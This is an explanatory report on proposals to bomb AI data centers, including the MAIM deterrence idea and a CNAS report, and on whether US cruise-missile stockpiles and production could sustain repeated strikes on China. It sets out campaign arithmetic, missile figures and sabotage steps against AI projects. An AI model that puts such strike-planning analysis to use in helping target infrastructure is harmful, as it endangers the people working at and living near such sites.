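# Precision munition stockpiles and whether strikes on AI facilities could be repeated

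## Why would a strike on AI facilities have to be repeated, and with what weapons?

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, most of which sit in large buildings called data centers. Some strategists argue that a state which feared a rival's AI programme could stop or slow it by attacking those buildings. One round of attacks might not be enough, because the owner of a wrecked data center can build another. The discussion mostly concerns the United States and China, which have the two strongest AI industries. A non-nuclear American attack on data centers deep inside China would rely heavily on long-range guided missiles. The United States has a limited number of these and wants them for other wars as well, above all a possible war over Taiwan.

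### The proposal

The idea of striking AI facilities reached a wide public in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international ban on training very powerful systems. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) applied it to great-power strategy. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, introduced mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

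Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people in every field of strategic importance. A state that built it first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and they would be able to act because an AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect. Each state should therefore expect sabotage if it races ahead, and hold back. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

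The three authors describe sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A worried state begins with espionage. It can then turn to covert tampering, for instance through insiders who corrupt a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. It physically attacks data centers only when these steps have failed, and the last stage is general hostility between the two states. The three doubt that physical attack would be necessary, but they advise governments to build big data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

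Critics dispute whether such threats would deter anyone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the case for MAIM by breaking it into three claims and two conclusions. The order of the steps also affects how many missiles are needed. If bombing comes after espionage and cyberattacks have failed, the state under attack has probably had warning, and perhaps time to disperse its chips.

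### The CNAS report and its reception

The idea caused a small international row in the late summer of 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, had written a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report, *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, exists or soon will. It examines how AGI would change the rivalry between the United States and China.

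The report's summary, introduction and recommendations on CNAS's website mention neither bombing nor data centers. The closest of the nine recommendations is for a practice exercise in which officials would work through when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. The summary also presents the stakes as lower than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. According to the summary, AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. That weakens the motive for a strike. *Sharper* (2026), CNAS's digest of its work, featured the report on 2 September, and the pending decisions it listed were about chip exports and the regulation of Chinese open-source models.

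Press accounts attribute stronger passages to the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that a state that has fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack. The article's subheading reads, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." A French article, Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report as calling this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

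At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy. Some accounts mixed his remarks at the event with the contents of the report. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language reaction whose title calls the idea utterly reckless, puts the nuclear comparison directly after the report's list of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures without marking it as a spoken remark.

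On a fair reading, Stokes wants the government to study whether strikes could work, including preventive ones before China has AGI, but regards them as the worst option on the list. Headlines made the message sound even stronger. Collins (2026) is titled *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, raised an objection that applies even to Stokes's milder position. According to 华侨网, he warned that any such strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and called it reckless to attack data centers over uses they might never have.

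Stokes left it to government agencies to work out which weapons an attack would need.

### What a data center is, and why destroying one is not enough

A data center looks like a plain warehouse from outside and contains long halls of chip racks, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, give figures that explain why AI data centers are so large. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Training an AI model can occupy more than 100,000 chips at once, and a single training run could soon need a gigawatt, fifty times the 20 megawatts a traditional data center might need.

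An AI data center needs land, a heavy grid connection or a private power station, water and data cables, all in one place, and none of it can be moved. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026), Connor Martin writes that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build.

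A strike on an AI facility may have to be repeated because the owner can resume the work elsewhere. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of these sites, but most customers had already resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. Cloud services like these are easy to move. A training run is harder to move because it needs many chips working together, but its owner can keep copies of the partly trained model elsewhere and continue once another cluster is free.

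The second case, by contrast, suggests that a single attack may do lasting harm to a country cut off from good chips. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company. Yandex's supercomputers there ran on American-designed Nvidia chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, according to Martin's article. China could replace lost chips more easily because it makes its own AI chips and obtains foreign ones despite American export controls. Within days, Ukraine also hit a data center that Russia's largest bank was still building. An attacker who wants to keep a rival's compute low has to strike new sites as well as old ones.

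A strike would have to be repeated mainly because so much new capacity is being built. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion. That leaves roughly $300 billion for everyone else, including China, so the Chinese build-out is much smaller than the American one, though still large enough to matter.

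A country whose compute is growing fast can quickly replace what an attack destroys. Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute today and plans to double its total every year, adding 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second. An attack today destroys 90 percent of its compute, leaving 0.1 units. If the country still receives the chips it planned to buy and has somewhere to put them, it will have 1.1 units after one year, which is more than before the attack but less than the planned 2. After two years it will have 3.1 units instead of 4. The shortfall stays at 0.9 units but becomes a smaller share of the planned total each year.

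Recovery depends on chips continuing to arrive. It would take longer if the strike frightened off investors and insurers, or if the attacker cut the supply of chips, so estimates of the delay have to allow for both. But most of the engineers survive a strike, along with their knowledge of how to train models cheaply and any trained models copied to another site.

### Tomahawk, JASSM and LRASM

Iran and Ukraine did their damage with drones launched at nearby countries. A data center is an ordinary industrial building, so wrecking one doesn't require an exotic weapon. A strike on China would be different because the attacker would have to cover a greater distance and get past air defenses along the way.

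An ordinary guided bomb has no engine and glides about 15 miles at most, so the aircraft that drops it must fly close to the target. Over China, that would mean a long flight within range of fighters and surface-to-air missiles. A stand-off munition is a guided weapon launched from far enough away that the ship or aircraft stays outside most enemy air defenses. Defenders may still shoot down the missile, but it carries no pilot, so the attacker loses only money.

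Three American cruise missiles matter most here. A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless jet, with wings and an engine that runs all the way to the target. The costs below are approximate, consistent with recent US defense budgets, and vary with order size.

| Missile | Launched from | Range | Warhead | Approximate unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Surface ships and submarines | About 1,000 miles | 1,000-pound class | $2 million to $2.5 million |
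| JASSM-ER | Bombers and fighters | More than 575 miles | 1,000-pound class | $1.5 million |
| LRASM | Bombers and carrier-based fighters | More than 230 miles (official minimum) | 1,000-pound class | $3 million or more |

Tomahawk is the oldest of them, in combat use since the 1991 Gulf War. It has the longest range and puts no aircrew at risk. A repeated campaign is harder to sustain with it because a warship that has fired its Tomahawks normally has to return to port for more. On surface ships, Tomahawks also take up space that could hold the missiles that protect the fleet.

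JASSM, the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, is shaped to be hard for radar to detect. The current version, JASSM-ER, has more than twice the range of the original. The aircraft that carry it can land, reload and fly again, which makes them better suited to follow-up waves, provided that their bases and refuelling tankers survive. But China measures some 3,000 miles from east to west, and because of JASSM-ER's shorter range, an aircraft would have to enter defended airspace before it could fire at a target far inland.

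LRASM, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, is a variant of JASSM built to sink ships, so it would hardly be used in an attack on data centers. It should still be counted because Lockheed Martin builds both missiles on the same production line, and LRASM is designed for targets like a fleet crossing to Taiwan. An air force that had used its JASSMs on data centers would want more of both missiles at the same time.

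### Stock and flow

Whether the United States could sustain such a campaign depends on its missile inventory and production rate, and on the defender's compute and rate of reconstitution, meaning recovery through repair, new construction or the reassignment of surviving chips. The initial strike's effect depends on how many missiles the United States has and how much compute the defender has. After that, the campaign depends on how quickly each side can replace what it has lost or used.

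Whether an attacker can keep repeating its strikes depends partly on *m*, the number of missiles it takes to put one AI site out of action, including those that fail or that defenders shoot down. Let *s* be the number of sites the defender brings into use each year, and *p* the number of missiles that factories deliver each year beyond those committed elsewhere. If *s* × *m* is no greater than *p*, the attacker can repeat its strikes indefinitely. If it is greater, the attacker has to draw on *a*, the missiles left after the initial strike beyond the reserve it keeps for other wars. That surplus lasts for *a* ÷ (*s* × *m* − *p*) years.

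In a hypothetical case, an attacker has 1,000 missiles to spare, needs 500 a year and receives 300. The yearly shortfall is 200, so the campaign can run for five years. If the defender spreads the same new chips over twice as many sites, and each site still takes as many missiles, the attacker needs 1,000 a year. The shortfall rises to 700, and the surplus runs out in less than a year and a half.

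Actual production is slower than the formula implies, because a missile ordered after the first strike arrives only after a procurement lead time, the months between Congress appropriating the money and the factory delivering the missile. However, the attacker does not need to hit every new site, only enough of them to keep the defender's usable compute below what an advanced training run requires. That threshold falls as engineers learn to train the same model with fewer chips.

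## How many long-range missiles does the United States have left?

The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret, so all public counts are outsiders' estimates. The most widely cited estimates imply that the United States had about 2,100 Tomahawks and 3,300 JASSMs left after its spring 2026 bombing campaign against Iran. Probably fewer than half of those JASSMs are JASSM-ERs, the extended-range version that an attacker would want for targets deep inside China.

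### Counting a secret stockpile

The estimates come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, oversaw military hardware purchases at the White House budget office under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, according to PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*. He and Park explain their method in CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 assessment of seven munitions.

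Cancian and Park start from the Pentagon's budget documents, which are public even though the inventories are not. The documents list how many missiles of each version the services bought and when the manufacturer is due to deliver them. Cancian and Park assume that a missile stays usable for 20 years, so they add up the deliveries scheduled from fiscal year 2005 to February 2026, the month the war began, leaving out missiles built for foreign buyers or for research. They then subtract 5 percent for training, factory testing and similar uses, as well as the missiles fired in earlier campaigns.

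Those earlier campaigns were small. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* (July 2026) lists at least 135 Tomahawks fired at the Houthis in Yemen under President Biden, 24 in the Twelve-Day War with Iran in 2025, and 16 at Islamic State sites in Nigeria that Christmas. American aircraft also used several dozen JASSMs in the raid on Venezuela in January 2026.

CSIS's method gives a prewar stock of about 3,100 Tomahawks and 4,400 JASSMs. Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace* repeat these numbers.

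The 20-year rule is probably the weakest part of CSIS's estimate. The Navy overhauls old Tomahawks to extend their lives, so some missiles past the cut-off may still work, while some younger ones may be in a workshop at any given time. The delivery dates are also a forecast from June 2025, so the estimate would be too high if production ran late. It could also be too low. *The Washington Post* reported a prewar stock of between 3,100 and 4,500 Tomahawks, a range cited in Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026), and CSIS's figure is at the very bottom of that range. If the top is right, the United States has about 1,400 more Tomahawks than CSIS estimates, which is more than CSIS's minimum for the number it fired at Iran.

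*The American Military's Center of Gravity*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives the Tomahawk a "burn rate" of 478 percent in its middle estimate. This is the number of missiles used in the war divided by the number bought in fiscal years 2022 to 2025 that had probably been delivered by the time it began. The ratio is so high because the Navy bought very few Tomahawks in those years. It shows that recent purchases could not have covered the war. POGO cautions that its procurement totals are not an estimate of the stockpile, which would have to include decades of purchases.

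### What the Iran war used

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire. Cancian and Park had to model the military's use of most munitions, but for Tomahawk and JASSM missiles they relied on numbers that defense officials had reportedly given to journalists.

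In late March *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had fired more than 850 Tomahawks in four weeks of the war, already a record for one campaign according to CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*. *The Wall Street Journal* later put the total at more than 1,000. Bloomberg reported that more than 1,000 JASSMs were fired in the first month, and *The New York Times* reported about 1,100 by the ceasefire, all of them JASSM-ERs.

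Nobody outside the government can check the leaked figures, but they seem better than POGO's estimate, which is based on open sources, past conflicts and assumptions about military planning. POGO's middle figure for roughly the first five weeks was 553 Tomahawks, a little over half of what officials told reporters.

A thousand Tomahawks is about a third of CSIS's estimate of the national stock, but it may have been nearly all of those within reach of Iran. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61, and each of the Navy's converted missile submarines carries up to 154. Because ships reload in port, a fleet can fire almost all the Tomahawks it has in the region while two thirds of the country's stock is in depots or on ships in other oceans. During repeated strikes, the Navy could therefore run short of loaded launch tubes well before it runs short of missiles.

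The pace of use also fell steeply after the first few days, when Iran's air defenses still worked and long-range missiles made up a large share of the strikes. Once American forces had destroyed many of those defenses, they switched to cheaper bombs dropped from nearby, and apparently kept cruise missiles for targets that were too distant or too well protected. The two cruise missiles together could have hit at most about one target in six, even if every missile went to a different target. John (2026), in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*, puts the cost of the major munitions used in seven weeks at $24 billion.

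### Why the percentages keep changing

CSIS has revised its figures several times. It first published *Last Rounds?* without the newspapers' final totals and added them on 24 April. CSIS rounded its estimates to the nearest ten, according to the note to the revised table, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions*. A second edition followed on 27 May. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* kept the totals of more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,100 JASSMs and gave current stocks as a range. It dealt mainly with replacement, which CSIS expected to take until late 2030 for the Tomahawk.

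By these figures, the war used about 32 percent of the Tomahawks and 25 percent of the JASSMs. In July, however, CSIS put the share at about one third for both. The latest edition, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026), appeared on 10 November, when President Trump was considering whether to resume the war. John's *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (2026) reports that this edition again puts Tomahawk use at about a third of the prewar stock. An automated news summary, J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), gives the same share for JASSM.

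The Tomahawk share rose from 27 percent to 32 percent because the reported number fired went from 850 to 1,000.

The JASSM figure is harder to explain. A third of 4,400 is nearly 1,470 missiles, about 370 more than the newspapers reported. The November edition also covers operations after the ceasefire, which may explain some of the difference, but in September, five months after the ceasefire, Axios still gave CSIS's count as more than 1,100. Loose rounding seems more likely, because the July article sorts its munitions into just two groups, about half used and about one third used, and a missile with a quarter of its stock used would fall in the second. About 3,300 JASSMs remained after the war if the figure was rounded, or about 2,900 if it was exact.

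Other analysts get different percentages from almost the same reports. In *Arsenal of Procrastination*, a July paper for the think tank JINSA, Ruhe and Cicurel (2026) say that the war used 42 percent of the JASSM-ERs. They use the same figure as CSIS, 1,100 missiles, but divide it by the prewar stock of JASSM-ERs alone, about 2,600, while CSIS also counts the original, shorter-range JASSM. For the Tomahawk, they still used the March figure of 850, so their percentage is lower than CSIS's. In August, the Council on Foreign Relations gave rounder numbers in *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, with Tomahawks falling from about 3,000 to about 2,000.

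| Estimate | Missile | Prewar stock | Used | Left | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Tomahawk | 3,100 | 1,000+ | about 2,100 | 32% |
| Ruhe and Cicurel | Tomahawk | about 3,100 | 850 | 2,250 | 27% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Tomahawk | about 3,000 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | about a third |
| Top of the range in Axios | Tomahawk | 4,500 | 1,000+ | about 3,500 | 22% |
| CSIS | JASSM, all versions | 4,400 | 1,100+ | about 3,300 | 25% |
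| Ruhe and Cicurel | JASSM-ER only | about 2,600 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 42% |

Some of these entries were calculated by subtracting or dividing published figures. The CSIS figures for remaining missiles leave out deliveries since February. That hardly matters for the Tomahawk, because the factory has been making fewer than 200 a year. But the Air Force has bought an average of nearly 500 JASSMs a year over the past decade, so a few hundred new ones may have arrived.

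During the war the Pentagon moved most of its JASSM-ERs to the Middle East, including missiles it had kept in the Pacific. Of the 1,500 that Ruhe and Cicurel believe were left, only about 425 were outside the Middle East. The others can be moved back, but that takes aircraft and time, and the Pentagon may not want to move them while a renewed war with Iran is possible.

### The range problem

The United States is not short of explosives, and the Iran war has not seriously reduced its supply of bombs fitted with JDAM kits, tail units that guide ordinary bombs to their targets. A 1,000-pound bomb with a JDAM kit costs less than $100,000. A JASSM missile delivers the same payload for $2.6 million according to the 2026 budget documents, up from about $1.5 million in earlier budgets. CSIS considers the JDAM equal to both the JASSM and the Tomahawk in precision and explosive yield.

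Fletcher (2026), in *US missile shortages create a range problem*, reports from the November CSIS study that, with long-range missiles depleted, American forces may have to fall back on weapons with a range of less than 300 miles. These include ordinary guided bombs, which can glide only about 15 miles.

Flying close enough to drop such bombs was acceptable over Iran after the first days because the United States had gained air superiority, so its aircraft faced little risk from enemy fighters and missiles. China's air defenses are far larger and more modern. An attacker that wanted to use cheap bombs on AI sites in the Chinese interior would first have to fight a major air campaign to make the skies safe enough, which would turn a limited strike into a general war before any data center was bombed. The opening of that campaign would itself use many cruise missiles.

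The problem extends to part of the JASSM stock, because the original JASSM's published range of only about 230 miles puts it with the shorter-range weapons. If about 3,300 JASSMs remain and 1,500 of them are JASSM-ERs, roughly 1,800 are the original version. That number is rough because it subtracts one organisation's estimate from another's. It also assumes that the war used only JASSM-ERs, as *The New York Times* reported. The original JASSMs are also among the oldest missiles, so they will be the first to reach the 20-year limit.

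For striking sites far from the coast, the United States has about 3,600 missiles (2,100 Tomahawks and 1,500 JASSM-ERs), plus any delivered since the war. Counting every Tomahawk and JASSM would give 5,400, which is 50% more than could be used at long range.

### The administration's denials

The Trump administration has denied a shortage. When CSIS published its May edition, the White House denied there would be any deficit, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said there is no munitions crisis. On 3 September, Trump wrote that reports of low stocks "are actually treasonous" and that the country had "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition", more than any war could require.

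Other official statements are hard to reconcile with this. Hegseth has also said that replenishing the stocks will take "months and years", depending on the weapon. In April, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told senators that the big manufacturers would need one to two years to expand output and that this "won't be soon enough". In June the White House asked Congress for $21 billion to replace munitions used against Iran. In July an unnamed American official told *The Washington Post* that the military did not have enough munitions to "safely sustain operations" in a wider war with Iran, and doubted that the White House knew this.

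The administration's explanations have varied too. It has at times blamed Biden for giving Ukraine too many weapons, and at times promised that factories would soon catch up. The Ukraine explanation does not apply to the missiles at issue here, because the United States has sent Ukraine neither Tomahawks nor JASSM-ERs. The Pentagon has been more candid about its own part. The Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* reports that Pentagon officials have often pointed to the short-term contracts they used to give manufacturers, which left companies unsure whether orders would continue from year to year.

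The denials are nearly right about some weapons. Trump's "mid to high grade" is not a military category, but if it means guided bombs and artillery shells, outside analysts agree that supplies are large. CSIS also concluded in the spring that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran. But the supply of Tomahawks cannot be "virtually unlimited". Even by the highest public estimate, only about 3,500 remain, which would last less than five months at the rate they were used in the Iran campaign.

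Congress's auditors agreed with the outside analysts on the main point. The Government Accountability Office's *DOD Munitions*, released on 19 November, refers to "persistent shortages" in its title. The audit found that the Pentagon has no overall plan connecting production and funding to the munitions it needs, and the department generally accepted the recommendations. Lawmakers had requested the review in a report on the 2025 defense bill (CDR Salamander, 2026, *GAO Looks at Munitions Shortfall*), so Congress was worried well before the war with Iran.

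The published audit, the public version of a classified report from September, does not identify which munitions are short because the Pentagon judged the inventory trends and shortfalls too sensitive to release. It therefore neither confirms CSIS's estimate of 2,100 Tomahawks nor rules out a figure more than a thousand higher. Public documents also do not show how many of the remaining missiles are ready to fire, or how many the Pentagon has already assigned to particular war plans.

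Even with the secret figures, people could disagree about whether there is a shortage, because that depends on how many missiles the next war would take. Ruhe and Cicurel calculate their requirement by multiplying the number of missiles used in the Iran campaign by 3.5, to cover a major war, a smaller one and a reserve. According to Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?*, the Pentagon's official "requirements" are more elaborate but still only rough estimates of expected need.

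## How fast can the missiles be replaced?

The Navy will probably need until late 2030 to replace the Tomahawks it fired at Iran. The Air Force should replace its spent JASSMs sooner, most likely in 2028, because it had been buying them in quantity for a decade while the Navy bought very few Tomahawks. The Pentagon signed a very large Tomahawk contract in August 2026, but it will add far more to stocks in the early 2030s than in the next three years.

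### From appropriation to delivery

CSIS divides procurement lead time into three stages. Administrative lead time runs from the appropriation to a signed contract. Production lead time runs from the contract to the first missile, and is long because some components take years to arrive. The last stage is delivery of the rest of the year's order, known as a lot, which usually takes less than 12 months.

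For the JASSMs in the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, CSIS expects the Air Force to take 6 months to sign the contract, then wait 36 months for the first missile and another 11 for the last. It would sign around the start of April 2027 and receive the missiles between April 2030 and March 2031, finishing almost four and a half years after the fiscal year began.

If Congress funded replacements on the day of a strike on AI sites, the first missile would arrive about three and a half years later. Current deliveries have the same delay. According to CSIS, the missiles that arrived in 2026 were bought with money that Congress provided before fiscal 2024.

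The contract may take longer than the estimated six months. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law with $150 billion for the Pentagon, including at least $7.7 billion for cheap weapons that factories can make in large numbers. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations study, that more than 90 percent of the money for these weapons was still unspent 13 months later. They blame a government shutdown and disputes within the administration, among other things. A repeat order for a familiar missile should go faster than an order for a new weapon, but a shutdown would delay both.

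### Why JASSM recovers before Tomahawk

The military bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, and only 57 in fiscal 2026. The Navy asked for 785 in fiscal 2027. CSIS expects the first of these to be delivered in March 2030, after a production lead time of 34 months, which implies a contract in May 2027. Before then, older orders will replace some, but not all, of the 1,000 or more Tomahawks fired at Iran. The stockpile would return to its prewar level late in 2030.

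Even these dates are less certain than they look. The Pentagon's budget books generally give no delivery schedule for missiles bought through special budget bills, and much of the 2027 missile money is in such a bill. Where a schedule was missing, CSIS estimated one from the latest lead times and factory capacity.

Sources disagree about how many Tomahawks Raytheon, the manufacturer, makes now. *US awards Raytheon $22.9 billion deal to boost Tomahawk output* (Stone and Ljunggren, 2026) gives a figure of 60 a year. CSIS puts recent output at less than 200. The Washington Examiner, citing a table in the same CSIS study, reports 207 deliveries last year and an existing capacity of roughly 600. The figure of 60 probably covers only American purchases, because it is very close to the Navy's latest order. By any of these estimates, Raytheon has been using about a third of its capacity or less,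 so the number of orders has limited recent output.

The JASSM factory has been much busier, with the Air Force ordering nearly 500 missiles a year over the same decade. According to Defence Industry Europe's *CSIS report says rebuilding U.S. advanced weapons stockpiles after Iran war*, 484 are due for delivery in 2026. CSIS therefore expects the stock to recover in "several months to a year".

CSIS's estimate seems too optimistic. At 484 missiles a year, replacing 1,100 would take about two years and three months, until the middle of 2028. Ruhe and Cicurel expect average deliveries of only about 370 a year through fiscal 2029, which would delay recovery until the spring of 2029. Even at 860 a year, the highest rate they think the existing plant could reach, replacing the missiles would take more than 15 months. CSIS's estimate could still hold if deliveries from several large past orders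 arrive close together, but 2028 looks like a safer guess.

| | Tomahawk | JASSM |
|---|---|---|
| Average US order per year, past decade | 86 | nearly 500 |
| Recent deliveries per year | about 200 or fewer | 484 |
| Normal rate (one eight-hour shift, five days a week) | 250 | 325 |
| Surge rate (several shifts, existing tooling) | 600 | 860 |
| Agreed production goal | more than 1,000 | none as of July 2026 |
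| War use replaced | late 2030 | probably 2028 |

The normal and surge rates in the table come from Ruhe and Cicurel, and the 2028 date follows from the delivery figures. At the recent pace, the two factories together deliver at most about 700 missiles a year, and some of the Tomahawks may go to allies. At that rate, the factories would need more than five years to produce 3,600 missiles, the number of long-range missiles the United States probably had left after the war.

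It is uncertain whether the JASSM line could speed up. CSIS thinks it is already running at its surge rate. Ruhe and Cicurel think it is above its normal rate but well short of the maximum, and they doubt it could stay above normal indefinitely. They may disagree with CSIS because Lockheed Martin also uses the line for other customers and for LRASM. Allies have ordered nearly 1,200 JASSMs in five years, or about 240 a year, and the Air Force alone bought 114 LRASMs in fiscal 2026. With the 370 to 484 JASSMs that the Air Force receives, the total is roughly 720 to 840 missiles a year. This total mixes orders with deliveries, and it is unclear whether the 860 covers LRASM, but it suggests that CSIS is closer to the truth and that the line could not speed up much.

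If so, extra JASSMs for strikes on data centers would displace LRASMs or allied missiles. The Air Force also wants more LRASMs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* reports a request for 156 in fiscal 2027 for $738 million, or about $4.7 million each.

### The new contracts

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract for Tomahawks with Raytheon, a unit of the defense company RTX. Raytheon said the deal would let it raise production to more than 1,000 missiles a year. The contract finalized a framework agreement from February, one of several that the administration has signed with big manufacturers. Under these agreements, the Pentagon commits to buying for up to seven years, and the companies invest their own money in factories and equipment.

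A figure like 1,000 a year is a goal for capacity, meaning what a factory could make if it had the orders, workers and parts. Output can stay far below capacity for years, as it has with the Tomahawk. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* stresses that a framework agreement does not itself provide funding. Congress still has to appropriate the money each year, and the Pentagon still has to turn it into orders. According to Ruhe and Cicurel, when manufacturers met President Trump on 24 June, they stressed that it would take appropriations, not just framework agreements, to justify the investment.

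JASSM and LRASM had no such agreement as of July, even though JASSM is better suited to follow-up waves and has the least spare capacity. Congress has authorized the Pentagon to sign multiyear contracts for both missiles, as it has for the Tomahawk and five other munitions, but the authorization does not include funding. In 2024 Lockheed Martin received two contracts for JASSM and LRASM worth $3.56 billion in total, much less than the new Tomahawk deal.

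### What Congress has paid for

Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026) puts the administration's fiscal 2027 request for missiles and related items at about $70.5 billion, compared with $24.4 billion the year before. The wider $1.5 trillion defense plan, however, depends on Congress passing both the regular defense budget and a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The reconciliation bill is supposed to supply $350 billion of the total.

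Missile funding depends heavily on the reconciliation bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions* reports $6.8 billion for Air Force missiles in the regular budget and $4.56 billion in reconciliation, so about 40 percent of the money would disappear if the reconciliation bill failed. That bill would also fund 92 percent of the Patriot interceptors requested for the Army and Navy.

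Congress had apparently passed neither by late November. On 11 August, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported that three of the four House and Senate committees had finished their versions of the spending plan. At the end of October, CSIS's *Defense Budget and Acquisition* page listed a new commentary on what might happen to 2027 defense funding after the midterm elections. On 26 November, *Fortune* still described the year's Patriot order as a request. The summer's contracts have been drawing on earlier money, including the regular fiscal 2026 budget and the 2025 budget law.

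CSIS's Tomahawk forecast of March 2030 already allows for several months of negotiation, so a budget passed early in 2027 need not cause a delay. If Congress waited until summer, or dropped the reconciliation bill and bought fewer missiles, the late 2030 date would slip to 2031 or later.

Even the full request would leave a gap. CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* calls the 2027 budget "necessary but insufficient", despite the large increase in purchases. One reason for the gap is that the Pentagon drew up the request before the war with Iran, as its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*). The Navy therefore wanted most of those 785 Tomahawks to enlarge its stock, but now needs them to restore its prewar stock. Ruhe and Cicurel object that the White House's extra $21 billion request would pay for only one year of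 purchases, while manufacturers need several years of steady orders before they will expand.

### Bottlenecks

Money alone cannot raise production quickly, because the manufacturers shed their spare capacity long ago. In 1993 the Pentagon told defense companies to merge or find other business, since it could no longer afford to keep them all. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense, the firms that sell complete weapons to the government, fell from 51 to 5. The remaining firms set themselves up to fill small, steady peacetime orders.

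The number of their suppliers also fell. Often only one company has the Pentagon's approval to make a given part, and a shortage of that part delays the finished missile regardless of assembly capacity. Approving another supplier can take years of testing. Doshi and colleagues identify rocket motors, seekers (the sensors that guide a missile to its target) and propellants as bottlenecks that limit production of several weapons at once.

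A Tomahawk needs a solid rocket motor to push it out of its launch tube before its jet engine takes over, so Tomahawk production competes for propellant and skilled labour with production of Patriot and other interceptors, which the Pentagon also wants in far greater numbers. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, has pledged more than $1 billion to expand a plant in Virginia. JASSM and LRASM are dropped from aircraft and need no booster. But Tomahawk, JASSM-ER and LRASM all use small turbofan engines from one company, Williams International, so a problem there could delay all three.

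Johnston (2026), in *U.S. Navy Accelerates Tomahawk Production Citing 'Current International Conflict'*, reported that in September the Navy modified a 2019 contract for a different missile so that General Dynamics would deliver extra Tomahawk warhead casings within nine months. A new contract, or a search for another supplier, would have taken much longer. Some of the casings will go into old Tomahawks that the Navy is overhauling. Overhauls can return missiles to the fleet well before 2030, but they add nothing to a stockpile estimate that already counts those missiles as usable.

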